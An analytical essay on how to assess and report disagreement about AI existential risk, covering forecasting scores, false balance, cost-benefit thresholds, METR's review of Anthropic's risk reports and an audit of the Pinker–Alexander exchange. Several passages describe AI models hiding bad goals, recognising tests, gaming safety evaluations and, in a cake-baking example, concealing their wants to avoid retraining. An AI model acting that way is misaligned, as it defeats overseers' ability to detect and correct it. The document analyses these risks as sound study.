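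Their deepest disagreement remained, and *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's side at the AI Futures Project, calls it "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that makes present limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the AI to hold it back. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement, so both teams recognise it as a crux.

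Evidence on this question is starting to arrive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July 2026 models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Crossing that threshold is well short of a self-sustaining loop, but Narayanan and Kapoor should now be a little less confident. Between April and November 2025, the other team's three members moved their median dates for strong AGI later, from 2028 to 2030, 2031 to 2035, and 2031 to 2033.

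Opponents can try a smaller version of this in one sitting. In Boeree's *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, after some ordinary debate, each man had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own. An organiser could make such an event more informative by asking both speakers for probabilities before and after.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check yet

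The institute paid participants in the 2023 study by the hour. It couldn't pay them for accurate forecasts about 2100, and forecasters who will never be scored face no penalty for being wrong. In 2022, Karger and colleagues described slow feedback as a central problem with forecasting tournaments about existential risk. One remedy is reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions.

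An organiser splits the forecasters into two similar groups that can't communicate, and asks each forecaster to predict the other group's median answer. Forecasters earn more the closer their predictions are. If a forecaster thinks the other group is working hard to find the truth, her best guess at its answer is her own best estimate of the truth. This gives her a reason to think carefully now, without waiting until 2100 for the outcome.

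Scoring a forecaster on how closely she matches another group's forecast rewards dishonesty if she thinks that group is wrong. Suppose she believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% but expects the others to say 1%. With squared-error scoring, she expects a penalty of (0.20 − 0.01)², or about 0.036, for answering honestly and none for saying 1%. A sceptic facing a panel of worried researchers would likewise expect to score better by overstating the risk. Splitting each camp evenly between the groups removes the most obvious unfairness, but anyone who knows something the rest have missed still scores better by keeping quiet about it.

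A high score on questions about the distant future therefore shows that a forecaster understands the other forecasters, and only indirectly that she understands AI. This makes the method a good way to check whether opponents have listened to each other. Suppose a concerned participant predicts that the median sceptic would jump to 15% if METR found the three dangerous abilities. The sceptics' recorded answer was 1%, so the organiser can immediately show her how badly she misjudged them.

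## Reporting the result and deciding while disagreement lasts

After weeks of discussion, concerned people and sceptics may still disagree by more than a hundredfold about the chance of catastrophe. An assessor has to report that disagreement fairly, and a government may have to act before anyone can resolve it.

### What an even-handed verdict contains

The assessor should give a separate verdict on each part of the claim, because the evidence is better for some parts than for others. Each verdict needs a range of estimates, the names of the people who made them, and an observation that would change it. With the figures that Carlsmith and Soares gave for the three-step argument, her table might start like this:

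| Part of the claim | Verdict | Range | Would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous abilities becomes possible by 2070 | Likely | 65% (Carlsmith) to 85% (Soares) | AI makes no progress on months-long projects by 2030 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | Unresolved | 35% (Carlsmith) to 95% (Soares) | Testers reliably expose models that researchers trained to hide bad goals |
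| Dangerous systems, once deployed, cause an existential catastrophe | Unresolved | 20% (Carlsmith) to 95% (Soares) | Defenders consistently win, or consistently lose, realistic trials against AI agents |

Both men think the risk is substantial, so the table doesn't include a sceptic's view. She should ask a sceptic to fill it in too, or acknowledge that the low end of each range is missing.

She should also declare who pays her, which camp her friends belong to, and what she believed before she started. A reader learns more from "I work for a charity whose main donor also funds AI safety research, and I began at 8%" than from a promise that she was impartial. If she ended at 12%, she should say which evidence raised her estimate.

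### False balance and the opposite mistake

Separate verdicts make it harder to fall into false balance, or treating unequal evidence as equal. The best-known study of the problem is about global warming. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 news articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. They compared the coverage with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Their results for human-caused warming cover 340 articles:

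| How the article treated human-caused warming | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% |
| Presented both views but emphasised the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Presented both views but emphasised doubts about it | 6.18% |
| Presented only the human contribution | 5.88% |

The second group came closest to what scientists thought. In every year from 1990 to 2002, the newspapers gave significantly more balanced accounts than the science justified. Boykoff and Boykoff didn't accuse reporters of political bias. Reporters often lack the time and expertise to check a scientific claim, so they quote someone from each side instead, and this habit can distort coverage even when every reporter is honest.

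A blog post, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), objects that surveys repeatedly found that Americans accepted the scientific consensus anyway. If so, the balanced articles did less damage than Boykoff and Boykoff thought. The post also fairly criticises the way they connect science to policy. They treated the need for immediate, mandatory action as part of the scientific consensus, but what governments should do also depends on people's values. *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, from the free-market think tank CEI, goes further and calls the study a case for censorship. But a newspaper can report a view in proportion to its support without suppressing it, as the articles in the second group did.

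Boykoff and Boykoff could measure newspapers against a published consensus, but there is no equivalent for superintelligence. A journalist who quotes one researcher on each side of whether advanced AI will have dangerous goals is describing a real division among researchers. She would create false balance if she gave equal weight to the view that AI has stopped improving, or if she gave both camps equal weight only because they were equally biased.

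The opposite mistake is to drop a view because few experts hold it. A journalist in 1930 who reported only what most scientists accepted would have left out Arrhenius's early estimate of global warming. Boykoff and Boykoff note that even equal time can be unfair to new and complex ideas, because they take longer to explain than familiar ones.

An assessor who gives a minority view a 5% chance should therefore report 5%, not 50% or zero. If she rounds it down to zero, no later evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. If she dismisses twenty independent views that each have a 5% chance of being right, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is right.

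### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why. If it bans companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it has to justify the loss to everyone who would have benefited, and it can't do that with a probability nobody can explain.

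They consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to use past cases, as insurers do. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers she compares him with, but nobody has past cases that resemble extinction caused by AI. Another is to use theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids this way because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI develops or how people will govern it.

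That leaves the judgement of forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy can't show which group to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better Brier score.

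They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and in AI safety circles a high estimate can signal commitment. Some scoring rules also discourage very low estimates. The logarithmic rule bases a forecaster's penalty on the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so if she says 0% and the event happens, her penalty is infinite. Under this rule, someone who says 0.0001% when the truth is 1% loses about eight times as much on average as someone who makes the reverse mistake. The Brier score penalises both mistakes equally, so this argument doesn't apply to every forecasting contest.

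In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might *underestimate* the risk. They think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That is a defensible rule for deciding whether to restrict AI, but not for estimating how dangerous it is, because an assessor who looked for errors in only one direction would get a biased estimate.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful for policy. She worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus and disclosed this at the top of her reply. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the simpler point that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented future, with no past cases or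 proven theory behind it.

People who refuse to state probabilities still rely on them when they make decisions. A government that rejects a costly safety measure because the danger seems remote has relied on an estimate of how likely the danger is, and writing that estimate down lets other people challenge it.

Another reader pointed out that even if everyone agreed on the risk, governments would still need to know how much a particular policy would reduce it. For an asteroid, they can compare trying to deflect it with doing nothing, but for AI there is no clear version of "doing nothing", because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

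### Combining probability with stakes

Suppose, however, that someone can estimate how much a measure would help. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk the measure removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the measure's cost. On average, the measure is worth its cost when:

> p × r × L > C, or L ÷ C > 1 ÷ (p × r)

If a measure removes a tenth of the risk, it pays at a 20% risk when the loss is more than 50 times its cost. At 0.12%, the loss must be more than about 8,300 times its cost. The last column below shows the most the measure could cost if the loss is eight billion lives, each valued at a deliberately low $1 million:

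| Probability of catastrophe | Loss must exceed cost by a factor of | Highest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (median concerned participant in the 2023 study) | 50 | $160 trillion |
| 5% | 200 | $40 trillion |
| 1% | 1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 0.12% (median sceptic in the 2023 study) | about 8,300 | $960 billion |

A $10 billion safety programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth its cost in every row, while a $10 trillion slowdown would be worth its cost only in the first two. The two camps can therefore agree on cheap measures without agreeing on how large the risk is. This is consistent with that study, in which several sceptics called even a small risk serious. But the camps also have to agree that the measure works. If the $10 billion programme removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would be worth $9.6 billion at a probability of 0.12%, slightly less than its cost.

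The formula can also reveal an unstated estimate. If officials accept that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk and cost a thousandth as much as a catastrophe, but reject it as not worth the money, they are acting as if the risk is below 1%. If they have another reason, such as thinking the measure unfair or illegal, they should say so, because a better estimate of the risk wouldn't change their decision.

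### What the calculation leaves out

**Side effects** can reverse the answer. A slowdown in one country might let a less careful country build superintelligence first. Suppose the slowdown removes a tenth of the original risk but adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of an equally bad catastrophe. Someone who puts the original risk at 20% would still favor the slowdown, because it removes 2 points. For someone who puts it at 0.12%, the slowdown removes only 0.012 points and so raises the total risk. She can therefore oppose it out of concern about extinction. Treating extinction as worse wouldn't change her mind, because that multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

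Delaying either AI or safety measures could do harm. Slowing AI could postpone medical discoveries, and some people would die waiting for them. Waiting for better evidence before adopting a safety measure could make it less effective. If a five-year wait halves the share of the risk that a measure removes, then at a 20% risk the possible loss must be 100 times the measure's cost, instead of 50 times, to justify the measure.

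Enormous stakes can make a policy seem justified even when the evidence is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this danger to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief because the reward is infinite. Suppose someone estimates that 10 million billion people might live in the future. Cutting a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction by a tenth would then be worth a million lives. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk of this kind from a one-in-a-trillion risk, so the choice of policy would depend on the size of the imagined population. Somebody else could also describe an equally unlikely scenario in which the same policy causes extinction.

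One safeguard is to count only people alive today at first, as the table does, and to use only probabilities that someone has defended with evidence. If a measure is justified only when future generations are counted too, it needs a separate argument, and the assessor should say so.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked that policies also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Both conditions are reasonable. An assessor can test each proposal at both ends of the range and list those that meet both conditions. Governments could agree in advance on what evidence would lead them to adopt an expensive proposal that passes only at the high end.

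### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the largest attempt at this kind of assessment for governments. World leaders commissioned the series at a summit in 2023, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. More than 30 people wrote it with guidance from over 100 experts, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is publicly worried about AI, but the contributors come from both sides of the debate. Kapoor was one of the writers, and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers. AI companies and civil society groups reviewed a draft.

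When opponents work on the same project, an obvious objection is harder to overlook, but they may still disagree with the result. According to its disclaimer, the document doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. The writers considered reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate", so readers can't tell which objections they rejected. Judges handle this better when they publish signed dissents. If Narayanan and Hinton each wrote a page naming the passages they would change, readers could see where the two disagree.

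Bengio and colleagues distinguish documented harms from uncertain dangers. For example, they report many cases of criminals using AI for scams, but little systematic data on how common or severe these are. They are less precise about the future, although Bengio writes in the foreword that the team drew on new research to include more specific scenarios and forecasts. They call it "plausible" that by 2030 AI progress will slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. Almost any outcome would fit that forecast, and "plausible" could mean 5% to one reader and 50% to another. A probability for each possibility would let people score the forecast later.

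The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, which keeps the evidence separate from the value judgements that Boykoff and Boykoff mixed with it. But it focuses on risks from the most advanced AI and leaves out several subjects covered in the first edition, including bias and privacy. AlgorithmWatch could fairly object that this choice also reflects a view about priorities, though the report states the choice openly and is meant to complement other assessments.

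An assessment also needs an expiry date. The February edition reports that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person half an hour. If that length doubled every three to four months, as Williams reports for a looser standard of reliability, the figure would have been six to ten times too low by December.

### METR's review of Anthropic

A company's assessment of its own products needs an outside check even more. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk assessment of its models, 186 pages long according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

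Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has many features of a fair verdict. It divides the case on misalignment into eight claims, such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and judges each one separately. Its limitations section lists ways the company could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the misalignment section. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than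 the public evidence suggested.

How long a verdict holds depends on the reason for it. Suppose one reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has dangerous goals and a 5% chance that, if it has them, it could cause a catastrophe. Another puts those chances at 40% and 0.25%. Both arrive at a risk of 0.1%. If a later model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, the first reviewer's estimate rises to 2% and the second's to 40%. A government told only that the risk was "low" would miss this difference.

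METR's doubt about detection also limits how much Anthropic's conclusion should reassure anyone. Suppose the company's methods would give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially put the chance of high risk at 20% would lower that estimate only to about 17% after seeing a "low" rating.

People on both sides could quote this review accurately but selectively, with sceptics reporting only that METR thought the risk was low and concerned people reporting only that it found the evidence inadequate. A section heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes both findings: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

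METR has judged a company's conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its argument that the risk from automated research was very low.

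The assessment should also consider METR's own interests. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These ties are a good reason to give less weight to METR's agreement that the risk is low, and more to its criticisms, since friendship with Anthropic's staff would make those harder to publish.

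Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it. METR reports that the company removed nothing, and that its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked.

Anthropic gave METR much more access for a later investigation but removed more of what METR wrote. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That could be a genuine safety concern, but a company trying to protect its lead would say the same thing.

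Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that transparency matters more for AI than for an ordinary audit because accountants have agreed rules for checking a company's books, while researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. A company's models may do well on safety tests only because training taught them to pass. Outsiders therefore need to see the evidence to work out what good evidence would look like. As a partial remedy, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

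## A worked audit: Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander spent two months arguing in public about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Pinker is sceptical and Alexander is concerned. Both have written about AI for years, so an assessor can check their accusations against dated statements.

### How the exchange went

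The risk of human extinction from AI was already in the news. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had caused a bigger stir than even the departure of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in 2024. On 20 September Alexander, frustrated by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate.

Pinker declined on 26 September in the online magazine Quillette. He argued that debates decided by an audience vote reward put-downs, reduce a complex issue to two sides and depend on who turns up. He had taken part in only one, which his side won, and he didn't think it had enlightened anybody. He suggested betting on verifiable predictions instead of on persuading a crowd. He also apologised for any offence he had given, and set out four arguments against the doom scenarios.

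Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on 6 October, that debates are bad for finding the truth. But he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's writing on AI was "dishonorable". He promised to answer the four arguments first and impugn Pinker's honour afterwards. Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that takes most of an hour to read. Four days later he continued his case on a podcast, Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026).

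The two men had admired each other. In *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced* (2021), Pinker ranked Alexander's essays above 99% of mainstream opinion pieces. A page of quotations headed *Steven Pinker* records Alexander telling readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect was beside the point and they should just evaluate Pinker's arguments, advice Alexander should have followed himself in October.

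### What each man claims

In September, Pinker called most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. He first argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He doesn't claim that AI is harmless, and Quillette printed his letter under a line saying that AI's dangers are real.

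Alexander listed his numerical estimates in the June 2026 essay *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "point of no return" as the point when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

| Alexander's estimates, June 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI by 2027 | 25% |
| AGI by 2034 | 50% |
| AGI by 2045 | 75% |
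| Point of no return within 10 years of AGI | 50% |
| The first AIs past that point want to eliminate humanity | 20% |
| If they don't eliminate humanity, its potential is permanently curtailed in some other way | 30% |

The last row covers AI that is only partly aligned, AI that serves an abhorrent regime, and disasters on the way to superintelligence, such as a nuclear war. Combining the last two rows gives 20% + (80% × 30%), or 44%. Alexander's estimate of extinction is 20%, so quoting the 44% as that estimate more than doubles it. Quoting only the 20% makes him sound about half as worried about humanity's future as he is.

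The 20% estimate is also conditional on some AI crossing the point of no return, at an unspecified time, and on companies continuing to work on safety about as hard as they do now. If they did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged, he would say 50%.

Pinker reported in November that Alexander puts the probability of extinction "between" one in five and one in three. Both figures are genuine, but they are three years apart. The one in three comes from Alexander's essay *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), where he admitted going back and forth more than he could justify. Treating the figures as a range hides that his odds halved, from 1 to 2 down to 1 to 4. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical commentary, gives Alexander's figure as 25% to 30%, so his odds may have risen since June. An assessor would have to ask Alexander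 for one number, with its conditions, before recording any change.

Both men could be right about their original claims. Most doom scenarios could be preposterous even if the chance of extinction is 20%, because a detailed story is nearly always wrong in its details. The scenario Alexander considers most likely also avoids doom. In it, AIs become as good at research as the best humans in the early 2030s. AIs then try to hide their intentions, but tools for detecting this succeed.

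The nature of intelligence doesn't settle the question of extinction either, since someone can reject Pinker's view of intelligence and still find extinction unlikely. In 2022 Pinker debated the nature of intelligence with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected much more from larger models than Pinker did. Yet when Alexander collected estimates of the extinction risk in March 2023, Aaronson's was 2%, the lowest on the list.

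### Pinker's forecasts

Alexander's most serious charge is that Pinker kept predicting that AI would stop improving, and kept being wrong:

| Year | Pinker's view, as Alexander gives it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI was unlikely to get more intelligent than it already was | Every later generation of OpenAI's GPT models was more capable |
| 2022 | Larger models would probably still fail simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two | GPT-4 solved them |
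| 2023 | "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | The length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling |

Alexander shows the 2019 and 2022 remarks as screenshots, which leave out the surrounding discussion. An assessor should therefore label those two rows as an opponent's account until she has read the originals in context.

Alexander says Pinker seems to have found it implausible, at each stage, that AI would get any more intelligent. But in his 2023 remark to Harvard's news service, Pinker doubted only that improvement would be exponential, which is compatible with expecting steady improvement. On METR's measure of task length, progress was exponential and then became faster, so he was still wrong about the pace.

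Nobody can give the remark a Brier score, because "I doubt" isn't a probability. If Pinker meant 40%, he would score 0.36, and if he meant 10%, he would score 0.81. Alexander also picked these three remarks knowing how things had turned out, so they aren't a full record of Pinker's forecasts.

The 2022 disagreement is the most useful of the three because both men made predictions before the outcome was known. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed simple problems. Alexander argued that larger versions would solve them, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. Alexander was right, which is a reason to trust him more than Pinker on how much models improve as they get larger.

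AI's recent progress is a much weaker reason to reject Pinker's argument about intelligence. Alexander notes that an OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of flowing liquids and gases. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes two years of progress as going from chatbots to the Riemann hypothesis. These results refute the view that AI would stall at school arithmetic. But mathematicians don't need laboratories, so the results are little evidence about whether a very intelligent system could skip the slow work of observing and experimenting. That is the part of Pinker's argument that bears on whether AI could quickly invent a weapon.

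Alexander also answers the claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he cites similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He sees the same pattern across generations of AI, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets. These patterns are good evidence that "smarter" is a meaningful word, but they don't show that being smarter helps equally with everything. In June, Alexander himself expected AIs to have "spiky" abilities, superhuman in some ways and idiotic in others, which puts him closer to Pinker on this point than their letters suggest.

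### The date in *AI 2027*

Pinker opens his November essay with a passage from *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others in April 2025. In it, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker then says that Alexander "has not given dates", but that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, "about six weeks from now".

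The passage he quotes sets the killing of humanity in mid-2030, not 2027. A reader of the essay who didn't know the scenario could easily think it predicted extinction within months.

Alexander had given dates too. *My AI Opinions*, the essay Pinker cites for the one-in-five figure, contains the dated probabilities for AGI in the table above. In Alexander's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Pinker could correctly reply that none of these is a date for extinction itself, but a reader learns much more from them than "has not given dates" implies.

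Pinker does accurately report that the authors' medians were "somewhat longer" than 2027. A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than her median. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong. Alexander held roughly this view when the scenario came out, saying there was only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as it described.

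The forecasters share the blame for the misunderstanding because they named their forecast after a year that at least one of them thinks is probably wrong, and they could have expected readers to remember the year.

By November 2025, three members of the team had also each pushed back their median date for strong AGI by two to four years. In June 2026, Alexander preferred the team's current dates to the earlier ones in the scenario, and he sided with Eli Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Since then, METR's finding that AI is speeding up AI research has made the early dates look somewhat less far-fetched.

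Alexander says he hasn't changed his mind since 2025, and that the scenario is "slightly faster" than his median. His median is 2034, seven years after 2027, so "slightly" understates the gap. In 2025 he also placed himself among the team members whose medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which suggests that his median has moved a little later without his counting it as a change.

Nobody can score the 2027 forecasts until the end of that year. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, Alexander's 25% will get a Brier score of about 0.06, a small penalty, and critics who call the forecast a humiliating failure will be wrong. If AGI has arrived, he will score about 0.56, and his admirers should remember that he thought it unlikely.

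The reversed-result check is awkward for both men. Alexander accepts *AI 2027* as an honest statement of odds, even though its forecast will probably miss, but he treats Pinker's "I doubt" as stubbornness. Pinker teases Alexander's team about a date they thought would probably be wrong, though he presumably wouldn't want readers to treat his own 2023 remark as a promise.

### The same questions for both

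**Interests.** Pinker has a position to defend. He expressed scepticism about AI doom in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book that argues for progress, so a catastrophe would undermine more than one of its chapters. His view also has an innocent explanation. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), by a blogger sympathetic to Pinker, points out that he did much of his research on the mental mechanisms behind regular and irregular verbs. A scientist who has spent years breaking one ability into its parts may well expect, with some reason, that intelligence is also a collection of parts.

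Alexander has his name on *AI 2027* and a large readership that knows him partly for his views on AI. His friends include people more pessimistic than he is, but he doesn't always agree with them. In October and November he argued against "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), a strategy in which worried employees leave AI companies and warn the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, criticised him for this from the more worried side, though he accepted that Alexander still supports a worldwide pause.

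Alexander looks independent because he annoyed his own camp in the dispute over SURA, but Buterin suspects he is loyal to a different group. Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks the AI scene around San Francisco has come to consider the interests of a narrower group of people, and that Alexander's plan reflects this. Independence and a different loyalty both fit the facts, so the dispute shows only that Alexander doesn't follow the campaigners.

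Alexander's reply to a charge against his allies is more revealing. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds to people who think AI companies warn of extinction to raise their share prices or shut out rivals. He calls all such stories "clearly false". Part of his evidence is the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which over half of 1,580 researchers gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. He says experts outside the big companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, but most of these respondents were academics, so the figure covers only one side of the comparison. He adds, without data, that the numbers would probably be higher now. His better argument is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, though the companies may still benefit from them now.

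**The strongest opposing argument.** In September, Pinker used the paperclip maximiser as his example of a preposterous scenario. Alexander had already described a version of the danger in 2023 that is harder to dismiss. All new technologies have bugs, which people usually notice and fix, but an AI's bug might be in what it wants. An AI trained to bake cakes might really want some odd arrangement of sugar and fat molecules that cake nearly satisfies. If it is clever enough to know that its makers would retrain it for this, it has a reason to keep baking excellent cakes until nobody can stop it. An assessor checking whether Pinker had answered the best case against him would look for his response to this argument before his response to the paperclips.

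Alexander quoted Pinker's first argument in full before answering it, which is good practice and too uncommon. He began with the easier half, whether AI will keep getting smarter. He had taken the harder half seriously in June, when he set out the objection that new technology requires tinkering, and that if each step takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can fit a century of steps into one year. He replied that technology already advances vastly faster than it did in 4000 BC, so the limit can't be fixed. That is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the past acceleration came from better thinking and how much from having more people and equipment.

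Alexander does much better than Pinker at saying what evidence would count against him. He attached dates and probabilities to AGI, and for nearly every estimate he gave reasons why it might be too high or too low. He also gave a 50% chance that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did, will come before the point of no return. His 20% estimate is harder to test, since he didn't tie it to any observation due by a particular year. Pinker was right to ask for verifiable predictions, but his own judgment of "preposterous" doesn't meet that standard.

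**Concessions.** Pinker apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity. Alexander conceded that debates are a bad way to find the truth and apologised, half-jokingly, for the podcasters who had pestered Pinker to accept a debate.

His most important concession came in June. He had settled on an estimate of 20% before he thought an international pause was realistic. He now gave a good pause a 40% chance, and noticed that this ought to lower his estimate to perhaps 12%. He left it at 20%, reasoning that pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and that a pause may only postpone the danger. He also admitted that he might be too attached to a number with "socially useful properties", one that sounds neither too high nor too low. An assessor should credit him for describing his possible bias so exactly, and account for it by recording his estimate as 12%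 to 20%.

| | Pinker | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | A published position since 2018, in a book about progress | Co-author of *AI 2027*, with a readership and friends who share his worry |
| Opponent's best argument | Leads with the paperclip maximiser | Quotes Pinker in full, but starts with the easier half |
| Counter-evidence | Asks for testable predictions | Gives dated odds for AGI, but none for extinction |
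| Concessions | Apologises for any offence | Admits he may be attached to his number |
| Main slips | "Has not given dates"; merges estimates from 2023 and 2026 | Overstates the 2023 remark; "clearly false"; "slightly faster" |
| Attacks on the person | Separates the man from the idea | Announces that he will impugn Pinker's honour |

Alexander comes out ahead. He has the better record on AI progress, makes claims that are much easier to prove wrong, and has examined his own number more critically. Pinker was more courteous, which helps when two people are trying to reason together but isn't evidence about AI. Each misdescribes the other's views in ways that favour himself, and Pinker's mistakes about the dates are more misleading than Alexander's mistakes.

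Alexander's advantage is mostly on AI capability and the speed of progress. His 20% depends on what the first AIs past the point of no return will want, and being right about trophies in 2022 is weak evidence about that. An assessor therefore has good reason to move towards his view on when AGI might arrive, but very little reason to do so on extinction. None of these findings shows that either man was reasoning towards a conclusion he wanted, since an honest person with a different prior could have made most of the same mistakes.

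### What the letters couldn't do

Robbins, writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, jokingly scored the exchange two and a half to one for Pinker. She also makes a serious complaint, that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" without learning what they disagree about. By her account, they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it rather than ban it. They could still disagree about a good deal, since Alexander also supports a negotiated pause.

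The letters put both positions on record, and writing gave each man time to quote the other accurately. But each published to his own readers, and neither had to get the other's approval for his summary before attacking it. In a joint study, a moderator would have stopped Pinker at "has not given dates" and Alexander at his account of the 2023 remark, and asked the other man whether the summary was right. Both would also have given a probability for the same claim, such as extinction caused by AI by 2070, at the start and again at the end. Without those probabilities, nobody can tell whether two months of argument changed either man's view.

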